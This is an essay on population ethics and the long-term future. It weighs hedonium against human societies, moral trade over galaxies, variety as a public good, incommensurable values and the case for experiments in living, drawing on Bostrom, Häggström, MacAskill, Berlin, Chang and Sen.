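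The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), asks what Yudkowsky's thesis that value is fragile implies about disagreements between humans. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a universe that repeats the best experience forever, which is one of the futures that Yudkowsky regards as worthless. Classical utilitarians might even split into camps that want slightly different kinds of perfect pleasure, "hedonium-1" and "hedonium-2", and each camp might regard the other's universe much as we would regard one full of paperclips. If we took this reasoning far enough, we would have to distrust our own future selves, since reading a book or falling in love could change our values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't go that far. He says the argument isn't airtight, that somebody needs to explain when and why similar values diverge, and that a great many people would create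 a future much better than paperclips.

A slight disagreement about value can be disastrous only if it is slight in familiar cases and large somewhere else. Suppose two hedonists score every possible world, and their scores never differ by more than 5 points. If one gives her favourite world 100, the other gives it at least 95. He gives no world more than 105, because she gives none more than 100, so he loses at most 10 points if she gets her way. He could lose far more if they agreed about the pleasures of every human and animal but disagreed about whether a bare reward circuit feels anything. If she filled the universe with such circuits, he would think it contained no pleasure.

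### Bostrom's preserve

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers an AI told to do whatever is objectively right. If hedonistic utilitarianism were the true morality, the AI would convert everything it could reach into hedonium, and we would probably all die. Bostrom suggests keeping a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where humans and animals could flourish for billions of years. By his count, a hundred billion galaxies would still become hedonium, so the preserve would reduce total pleasure by only about one part in a hundred billion.

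Bostrom doesn't claim that the preserve would be morally permissible if hedonistic utilitarianism were true. He says that anyone who preferred it, as he is inclined to, would not always put moral permissibility first but could still place great weight on morality.

In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) doubts even that. The two plans differ only in what happens in the Milky Way, so he thinks the hedonium elsewhere is irrelevant to the choice. In his illustration, the preserve might hold 10²⁴ thriving beings where hedonium would have supported 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. Choosing the preserve would then be many orders of magnitude worse than every other immoral act in our planet's history. He compares Bostrom's point about fractions to excusing a murder because more than 7 billion people are still alive. Yet Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for the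 preserve and says he doesn't know what he would do.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the preserve an "astonishing compromise". He notes that an AI might not act on the true morality of its own accord. Its designers would then have to choose its values, and might have to decide between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe.

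Häggström's objection is correct for anyone who accepts the total view. That view is separable, so what happens in other galaxies doesn't reduce the loss in this one. But fractions matter when hedonists don't control the whole universe and have to negotiate with people who want something else.

### How exchanging galaxies can help both sides

Ord (2015) points out in *Moral Trade* that people with different moral views can trade so that each thinks their own view is better satisfied, just as two children can swap packed lunches if each prefers the other's. In an example from the effective altruism wiki entry *Moral trade*, Greg cares a great deal about Paul becoming a vegetarian, and Paul cares just as much about Greg giving more to the poor. Paul gives up meat, and in return Greg donates 1 per cent of his income to a charity that fights poverty.

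The same kind of trade could work with galaxies. In an invented example, Hana and Noah control 10 nearby galaxies and 990 distant ones, and each owns half of each group. Hana is a hedonist who wants as much hedonium as possible and doesn't care where it is. A galaxy of hedonium is worth 0.1 points to her, so her maximum score is 100. Noah wants thriving human societies, mainly close to home. A nearby galaxy of them is worth 9 points to him, and all 990 distant ones together are worth only 10, so his maximum score is also 100. Neither gains or loses points from what the other builds.

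| Plan | Hana's score | Noah's score |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonium everywhere | 100 | 0 |
| Human societies everywhere | 0 | 100 |
| The same half-and-half mixture in every galaxy | 50 | 50 |
| Each develops the galaxies they own | 50 | 50 |
| Noah takes all the nearby galaxies, Hana all the distant ones | 99 | 90 |

If Hana trades her 5 nearby galaxies for Noah's 495 distant ones, both nearly double their scores. No mixture repeated in every galaxy can give both of them scores this high. A mixture that gave Noah 90 points would have to use 90 per cent of the matter for human societies, which would leave Hana with 10 points.

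The result resembles Bostrom's preserve, but Häggström's objection doesn't apply to it. Hana gives up 5 galaxies and receives 495, so the deal creates more hedonium. If she had owned all 1,000 galaxies from the start, she would have had no reason to give Noah any of them.

The gain comes entirely from their different attitudes to distance. If Noah valued every galaxy equally, as Hana does, no exchange could help him without hurting her.

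### When trade captures most of the value

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a similar bargain. If most people wanted a fairly ordinary utopia and a smaller group were total utilitarians, the majority could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians could have every other galaxy within reach. Each group would get close to the best possible future by its own standards, even if one group were much smaller than the other. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He owns a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, but he could buy most of the coins because most owners would rather have his money.

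People in a very advanced civilisation might also differ in how soon they want resources, and in how they feel about unavoidable risks, such as the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Some might want rocky planets to live on, while others want to preserve beautiful regions of space. Superintelligent advisers could find bargains that humans would miss, and might be able to draw up contracts that nobody could break.

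Trade does much less for people whose views are linear and who don't discount what is far away in space or time. Two such groups both want as many galaxies as possible, and each ends up with roughly the share it began with. Similar values may not help. In another of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, and they agree that nobody can worship both at once. Either of them could probably gain more by trading with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment, than with each other.

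If the correct moral view is linear, a lot depends on how much its supporters own before any trade. Such views are unusual today, and altruistic people are especially likely to hold them. But great wealth might lead people to spend more on their hardest desires to satisfy, which could be for endless copies of themselves or more shrines to their own image. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if 1 person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences, these altruists might be about 1 in 100 of those with roughly linear preferences of any kind. If they agreed, were right, and owned resources in proportion to their numbers, they could achieve only about 1 per cent of the possible value.

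The timing of a bargain could also matter. People today might be satisfied with a deal that gave them the goods they quickly get enough of. Once extremely rich, they would already have those goods, and their remaining wants might be linear and much harder to meet.

### Threats and unwelcome neighbours

Hana and Noah reach a deal easily because neither objects to what the other builds. Suppose instead that Noah thinks hedonium is bad, and each galaxy of it takes 0.1 points off his score. Without a deal, Hana's 500 galaxies cancel out his 50 points, and the full exchange would leave him at −9. If he instead offered only 6 distant galaxies for her 5 nearby ones, he would score about 45, and Hana would have one more galaxy of hedonium than without a deal. Noah would still be far from 100, because Hana won't accept any deal that leaves her with fewer than 500 galaxies of hedonium.

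Noah's dislike of hedonium would also expose him to threats, because a neighbour who didn't want any hedonium could threaten to build it unless he handed over resources. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's version, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Bob will probably think the world would be better if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats closely, and that researchers are reluctant to publish about them because learning about the subject can make threats more likely.

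Even a few carried-out threats could spoil an otherwise excellent future. If they used up a small but meaningful share of all resources, Moorhouse and MacAskill think the future would be likely to achieve most of its possible value only if value has an upper limit, bad things don't weigh very heavily, and we subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. If good and bad things have separate limits of equal size, a large enough universe would probably reach both and be worth nothing overall. On unbounded views, the outlook is poor if bad things weigh heavily and uncertain if they don't. If society could prevent such threats, Moorhouse and MacAskill think the future would fail to achieve most of its possible value only on the linear views.

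Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably stopped threats. They also suspect that people with the correct moral view would be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Ordinary politics could also do damage, since a majority might ban something that it didn't especially value but a minority valued highly.

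### Variety as a public good

Dividing the universe among different groups produces variety only if the groups want different things. MacAskill thinks they could all fill their regions with the same kind of life even if everyone wanted the universe to be varied. If people all try to make their own lives as good as possible, they may all choose the same best life, or one of a few best lives. Variety would then be a public good, like clean air, which everyone wants but nobody has enough reason to provide alone.

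For example, suppose 1,000 people can each choose between the best life, which is worth 10 points to the person living it, and a distinctive life worth 9. They all value variety, and each of them thinks every distinctive life makes the world 0.01 points better. Anyone who switches alone to a distinctive life loses 1 point and gains 0.01, so nobody switches. If they all switch, each loses 1 point and gains 10, so they would all prefer an agreement to switch. This case somewhat weakens Thornley's complaint that variety benefits nobody, because each person prefers the varied world even though their own life is slightly worse in it.

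The problem arises because people care more about their own lives than about the lives of others. A perfectly impartial person who thought variety was worth the sacrifice would switch without waiting for an agreement. An agreement is also no use to hedonists who don't value variety. If only a few people care about variety, they would have to pay others to live differently.

### Whether opponents could share one arrangement

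Instead of dividing the galaxies, people could look for a hybrid arrangement that they all valued. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, hedonists and people who mainly want wisdom agree to build a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. If each side began with half the resources, the shared society would have to be more than half as good as the best possible result by each side's standard. Otherwise, at least one side could do at least as well alone.

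Hedonists might not find such a society attractive. In the earlier example, a complete person used 50 times as much energy as the reward circuitry alone. A wise being who needed all of a person's faculties, and felt no more pleasure than the circuitry, would produce only 2 per cent of the pleasure that the circuitry could produce with the same energy. But if Armstrong is right that real happiness requires a working memory and expectations that can turn out wrong, even the most efficient blissful mind might have much of what wisdom requires. Hedonists would then give up far less pleasure by accepting a hybrid.

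It would be easier to add happiness to a society that people were going to build anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if most people cared little about the welfare of digital beings but could improve it cheaply, a minority who cared more could pay them to do so. For instance, Noah might let Hana pay to make the people in his cities happier, as long as they still led the kind of life he valued.

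Some admirable qualities may be hard to combine with constant bliss. It is hard to see how somebody could show courage without ever being afraid, or love a friend without some grief at his death. Pearce's proposal that people should always be happy, but more so at some times than at others, might preserve part of what we admire, but a hedonist would have to accept less than the maximum pleasure. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt hybrids between linear views for a similar reason. If each side's best arrangement is highly specific, a compromise is unlikely to give either side much more than it would get by keeping its own resources.

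### One person who is unsure

A single person who cannot decide between moral theories faces a similar choice about how to use the universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill think we should be highly uncertain about which view of value is correct. They recommend reserving a small share of resources for views that are easy to satisfy, because that share could be enough to achieve a nearly ideal future on many of those views.

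Suppose Priya controls all 1,000 galaxies and thinks that either Hana's theory or Noah's is true. She treats the best possible universe as worth 100 points on both theories and wants to maximise expected value. If she is more than about 1 per cent confident in Noah's theory, she should use the nearby galaxies for human societies, because they are worth 90 times as much to him as to Hana. She should turn the distant galaxies into hedonium unless she is at least 91 per cent confident that Noah is right. If her confidence in Noah's theory is between these two levels, she should therefore choose the same division that Hana and Noah reached by trading.

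That result depends on Noah's special concern for nearby galaxies. If he valued every galaxy equally and Priya were 60 per cent confident in Hana's theory, each galaxy would have an expected value of 0.06 points as hedonium and 0.04 as human societies. She should make them all hedonium, for an expected score of 60. Splitting the galaxies 60/40 between hedonium and human societies would lower the expected score to 52. Häggström's reasoning about the preserve applies again, because the hedonium she has already made doesn't affect the expected value of the next galaxy.

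Priya would need some aim other than maximising expected value to justify a split between two linear theories. She might refuse to risk everything on one theory, since the split guarantees at least 40 points, while filling every galaxy with hedonium brings a 40 per cent chance of getting nothing. Or she might treat the theories like people with claims to resources in proportion to her confidence in them. Neither policy is unreasonable, but both lower the expected score, and a strict maximiser will ask why moral uncertainty should make her more cautious than other kinds of uncertainty do.

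The shared 100-point scale is also open to question, because neither theory tells Priya which scale to use. If she instead counted happy beings, using Häggström's numbers, a galaxy of hedonium would be worth about 10²¹ times as much as a galaxy of human societies. Even a tiny chance that Hana was right would then justify turning the Milky Way into hedonium.

Alexander's own uncertainty is different because he feels the pull of several moral theories at once, as though his rule were to follow both the Red Line and the Green Line. A universe that followed only one theory would seem repugnant to him because it would be so far from the others. Splitting the galaxies between theories would not help him much, since he would find something repugnant in both halves.

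## The case against seeking one best arrangement

Priya could not weigh Hana's theory against Noah's without a scale that covered both. Some philosophers think the same difficulty arises within a single set of values, because nothing settles how much bliss a given amount of beauty is worth. If they are right, there may be no best arrangement of matter for a civilisation to find. Other critics object that even if a best arrangement exists, nobody could identify it in advance, because people discover what is worth caring about by living in different ways.

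### Goods that cannot live together

In an address published by The New York Review of Books in 1988, the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin said that most of the great Western thinkers believed every genuine question has one true answer, and that the true answers fit together into a single whole. Reading Machiavelli made him doubt this. Machiavelli admired the strength and courage of the Roman Republic and remarked that people who practised Christian humility could never build such a state, but he did not claim that the Christian virtues were false.

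Berlin thought that some ultimate values exclude others. In his view, rigorous justice is incompatible with mercy, spontaneity is incompatible with organised planning, and "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs". He therefore considered a perfect world containing every good thing "conceptually incoherent", and argued that anyone who promises a world where justice and mercy never conflict must mean something else by those words.

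A large civilisation could avoid some of these conflicts by putting a Roman republic on one planet and a community of monks on the next, then repeating the pair. It couldn't avoid the conflict facing a judge who has to sentence a thief, since no sentence is both fully just and fully merciful. But options that exclude each other can still be ranked. A farmer can't use one field as both an orchard and a lake, yet she may know which she prefers. Berlin recommended compromises, with "so much liberty and so much equality", and a civilisation could look for the best compromise and repeat that.

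Berlin's remarks about whole cultures are harder to answer. The Homeric Greeks were cruel to the weak but created the *Iliad*, which we could not do. We have our sciences, but Berlin, following the philosopher Giambattista Vico, did not see our culture as an advance on theirs. If neither culture is better, there may be no best compromise between them either.

### What it means to lack a common scale

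The philosopher Ruth Chang calls two things incommensurable if no unit of measurement can represent the value of both. They are incomparable if no comparison between them holds. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang traces the word "incommensurable" to the Pythagoreans, who discovered that the side and the diagonal of a square have no common measure. If the side is 1, the diagonal is √2, which can't be written as a fraction of whole numbers. The two lengths no longer count as incommensurable, because the real numbers include both.

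Options can be ranked without a common unit of value. The economist Amartya Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, points out that someone who loves bananas and hates apples can choose a banana without measuring the two fruits in the same unit. A judge can rank three violinists without giving them scores. A civilisation with incommensurable values could not add them together, but it might still be able to rank arrangements of matter, and that ranking could include a best one.

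There may be no best arrangement if some options cannot be ranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. They don't seem equal either, because if they were, a slight improvement to the legal career would make it the better one, and that seems wrong. The same reasoning seems to apply to whole worlds. It is hard to say whether a galaxy of epic poets is better than a galaxy of scientists, and giving every scientist one more pleasant afternoon wouldn't settle the question.

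Hedonists may have this problem too, even though they recognize only one value. Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, quotes the philosopher Franz Brentano, who thought it foolish to say that the pleasure of a good cigar, multiplied by 127 or by 1,077, would match the pleasure of a Beethoven symphony. If Brentano was right, hedonists can't rely on a common unit of pleasure. Heathwood also questions whether pluralists lack a common unit. If friendship and achievement both make a life go better, it seems they can be compared by how much they contribute to a good life.

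### Best and unbeaten

An option is best if it is at least as good as every alternative, and unbeaten if no alternative is better. Sen, who calls these options "optimal" and "maximal", gives the example of a man named Ashraf. Terrorists threaten to destroy the ancient city of Nineveh, without killing anyone, and to kill a thousand people somewhere else. Ashraf can prevent only one of these crimes. Sen thinks that Ashraf could reason as well as anybody and still be unable to rank the two choices. Neither would then be best, but he would have good reason to choose either one over allowing something far worse, such as the destruction of all Iraq.

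In the earlier example, with design A for beauty, design B for bliss and the hybrid C, suppose the civilisation has no exchange rate between beauty and bliss. It ranks one world above another only if the first has at least as much of both and more of one.

| World | Beauty | Bliss | With only the poor hybrid available | With the good hybrid available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All A | 1,000 | 0 | Unbeaten | Unbeaten |
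| All B | 0 | 1,000 | Unbeaten | Unbeaten |
| Half A, half B | 500 | 500 | Unbeaten | Worse than all good C |
| All C, poor version | 400 | 400 | Worse than half A, half B | Worse than half A, half B |
| All C, good version | 600 | 600 | Not available | Unbeaten |

If the engineers have only the poor hybrid, the civilisation cannot rank all A, all B and the half-and-half world against one another. None of the three is best, yet all are unbeaten, and two of them consist of a single design. If the engineers have the good hybrid, the half-and-half world drops out, and every unbeaten world in the table is uniform. (Mixtures of the good hybrid with A or with B are also unbeaten.)

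Someone who appeals to incommensurability can therefore deny that anyone must fill the universe with bliss, but can't show that filling it would be a mistake. The appeal gives just as little support to those who favor variety. MacAskill notes that if only levels of wellbeing matter, a world of identical excellent lives is either better than a varied one or incomparable with it. Even if the two are incomparable, it doesn't follow that the varied world is better.

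Most people have at least a rough exchange rate between their values, and would give up one unit of beauty for 900 units of bliss. A rough rate rules out a best world only if the range of acceptable rates is wide enough. Suppose the civilisation adds its values together and thinks a unit of bliss is worth between 0.8 and 1.25 units of beauty, with no more precise figure being correct. A world of good hybrids then scores highest at every rate in the range, so it is best. If the range instead runs from 0.5 to 2, all A scores highest at one end and all B at the other, so no world is best.

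### When one value trumps another

The philosopher James Griffin also counted "trumping" as a kind of incommensurability. One value trumps another if any amount of it, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other, however large. Trumping still allows every option to be ranked, and it strongly favours uniformity. If beauty trumps bliss, the civilisation should make all 100 units of matter into A. The good hybrid would sacrifice 400 units of beauty, and no amount of bliss could make up for the loss. Bliss would matter only for choosing between equally beautiful worlds.

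Diminishing returns make no difference here, because even a tiny gain in beauty outweighs everything else. The civilisation would have a reason to build some B only if extra beauty eventually added no value.

Griffin's weaker form, "discontinuity", allows a little more variety. In one version, once there is enough bliss, any amount of extra beauty is better than any amount of extra bliss. If 200 units of bliss are enough, the civilisation should build 20 units of B and 80 of A. With a billion units of matter, it should still build only 20 units of B.

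John Stuart Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures has a similar effect. Mill thought that intellectual pleasures can outweigh any quantity of bodily pleasure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pluralism. A follower of Mill would object to a galaxy of bare reward circuits, because one life of thought could be worth more than all of it. He would want the repeating unit to be a mind capable of the highest pleasures, but Mill's distinction gives him no reason to want different minds in different places.

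People sometimes mistake a refusal to compare two values for trumping, the view that one always outranks the other. Most of us would be indignant if someone offered us a large sum to leave our spouse for a month. Raz denied that companionship is worth more than money. If it were, a person who took the money would be acting against reason. In his view, believing that the two are incommensurable is part of what makes someone capable of companionship. So a designer who worked out how much bliss would compensate for a lost friendship might have made himself unfit for friendship. That is a reason to distrust the designer, but it doesn't settle what he should build.

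### Whether comparison is possible after all

Some philosophers, including John Broome, think apparent cases of incommensurability are really cases of vagueness. Just as there is no exact number of hairs below which a man is bald, there may be no exact point at which a legal career becomes better than a musical one. In borderline cases, it would be neither true nor false that one is better.

This view supports uniformity more than one might expect. Suppose the civilisation adds its values together and has only the arrangements A, B and the poor hybrid. Then at any exchange rate between the values, either a world of all A or a world of all B is at least as good as every other world. So if the exchange rate is vague, the civilisation could still be sure that some uniform world is best, even if there is no fact about which one.

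Chang thinks two things can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls this fourth relation being "on a par", and her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Her argument uses a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with someone plainly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang argues that one small step in a single respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with everyone in the line, including Michelangelo. Critics dispute the argument, and it resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else.

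Chang holds that we can have adequate reason to choose an option only if it is comparable with the alternatives. Options on a par would meet that condition, but parity would not give us a best arrangement, because such options are neither better than one another nor equal. *Incommensurability and Intransitivity in Longtermism*, a forum essay, uses parity to question whether all possible futures fit on a single scale of welfare. That seems a fair challenge to precise calculations about the far future, but even without a single scale, a flourishing galaxy is better than one full of torture.

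Sen thinks a choice is justified if no alternative is ranked above it. His example is Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it could not work out which was better, though either would have been better than starving. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he uses "decisional inescapability" to mean that we may have to choose before we have finished judging. A civilisation that left every galaxy empty because it could not rank its plans would make the same mistake as the ass if any of those plans was better than emptiness.

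Letting the civilisation choose any unbeaten option also creates a problem. It might turn its planets from scholarship to music, then to a slightly worse form of scholarship, then to a slightly worse form of music. Each change might be permissible on its own, yet the last musicians would be worse off than the first. Chang answers that when our existing reasons run out, we can commit ourselves to an option and so create new reasons to keep to it. Broome suggests that someone who chose law over music has already decided against any inferior musical career, and can change her mind only by disowning her earlier choice. Both answers favour settling on one plan, which may be uniform.

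### Experiments in living

Sen distinguishes incomplete rankings that no amount of reasoning could complete from those that more information or thought might complete. The second kind leads to the other main objection, which is that this information comes from people's lives.

*Optimization and its Discontents*, a 2026 essay from the Cosmos Institute, an organisation that supports technologists interested in philosophy, argues against MacAskill's theory of variety. It draws on Wilhelm von Humboldt, who wrote that even the freest person is "thwarted and hindered in his development by uniformity of position". Humboldt thought that people need a variety of situations as well as freedom to develop their powers. About sixty years later, Mill argued in *On Liberty* that nobody can tell by reflection alone which way of life will suit which person, but that a society that allows "experiments in living"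 gradually learns which lives are worth having.

Humboldt's argument is easier than Mill's for a defender of uniformity to accept. It concerns the variety a person encounters while growing up, and copying a varied planet doesn't reduce that variety. Mill's argument is about knowledge, and exact copies add none, because the same experiment run in exactly the same way on a trillion planets produces only one result.

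*The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) describes a draft paper in which the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen extend the argument to morality. They think society benefits when some people develop unusual moral visions. Most of these visions will be mistaken, but a few may be advances, as the case against slavery was. A civilisation that had made itself uniform before anyone opposed slavery might have copied slavery across the galaxy.

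The Cosmos Institute essay goes further and treats variety as necessary for value to arise. Craftsmen, traders, families and communities each know something about what is worth doing that nobody else knows, and much of this knowledge exists only in what they do. Markets, the common law and science let people use this scattered knowledge without anyone collecting it. The essay also cites the philosopher Karl Popper's point that if knowledge grows, we can't know today what we will learn tomorrow. A theorist who ranks possible futures therefore has to guess what their inhabitants will discover and come to value.

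According to the essay, MacAskill was right to prefer varied lives to copies but wrong to think he could derive the best future from a formula, especially one he had fitted to his own intuitions. When a reader asked whether this meant giving up theory altogether, the author replied on the Cosmos Institute blog that the objection was to encoding one's preferences in a function and then presenting the output as derived rather than chosen. The author acknowledged that MacAskill is open about doing this.

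That concession greatly weakens the charge. The essay also ranks futures itself, though less precisely, when it calls some much better than others. Popper's point is a good reason to doubt detailed rankings, but we can still know that a future of universal torture would be bad.

### Whether the search could end

The argument from discovery is a strong reason not to choose one pattern now and make it permanent. MacAskill sees the same danger, and compares history to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may set in a beautiful or deformed form (quoted in Schliesser 2022, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*).

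The argument less clearly counts against a uniform universe reached after a long and open search. Philosophers distinguish a standard for judging outcomes from a method for making decisions, because aiming too directly at a goal can make it harder to reach. A hedonist can believe that the best universe repeats one experience and still recommend a million years of free experiment as the way to find it. One reader of the Cosmos Institute essay similarly suggested that if nobody can compute the best future, perhaps we should compute the process by which people discover it.

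An invented example shows how such a search might end. A civilisation has a million star systems. It tries a different society in each of k systems, then copies the most successful one into all the others. The quality of each society is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and one trial reveals it. On average the best of k societies has a quality of k/(k + 1), so the expected total is

k/2 + (1,000,000 − k) × k/(k + 1).

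This is highest when k is about 1,400. The civilisation should therefore use about 0.14 per cent of its systems for experiments and fill the rest with copies of the winner. With more territory, it should run more experiments, but they would take up a smaller share of its systems, so the universe would be more uniform. With a trillion systems, the share would be about one part in 700,000.

The result depends heavily on how quality varies. If there is no ceiling on quality, and a society ten times as good is always a hundred times as rare, the civilisation should use about a third of its systems for experiments, because the next discovery might be enormously better than anything so far. The other two-thirds would still be copies. The example also assumes that value adds up across systems, which anyone who values variety for its own sake would reject.

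Berlin gave a reason to think the search would never end. In his view, every solution to a social problem creates a new situation with its own needs and demands, "and so on, forever—and unpredictably". Children who inherit the freedom and comfort their grandparents longed for face new problems. Berlin's argument fits human history well, but it may not apply to a civilisation that can choose its inhabitants' minds, because such a civilisation could create people who would never want anything new.

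Berlin would have hated settling on one best arrangement. He thought that if everyone accepted the same goals, only technical problems would remain, and people would stop using their moral and artistic imagination. If he was right, the search for what to value is part of what makes life worthwhile, and ending it would be a loss even if it had succeeded. The Cosmos Institute essay seems to agree when it describes true value as the product of people working out what is worth caring about. But someone who holds this view could still favor a uniform arrangement made of copies of one planet, whose inhabitants spend their lives working that out.

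Mill's argument remains relevant as long as the civilisation might be wrong, and the civilisation could never be certain that it would learn nothing from the next experiment. It could keep a few systems for new ways of life with a small share of its resources. It would also have a reason to prefer a repeating unit that contained people who could notice a mistake, argue about it and change their minds.
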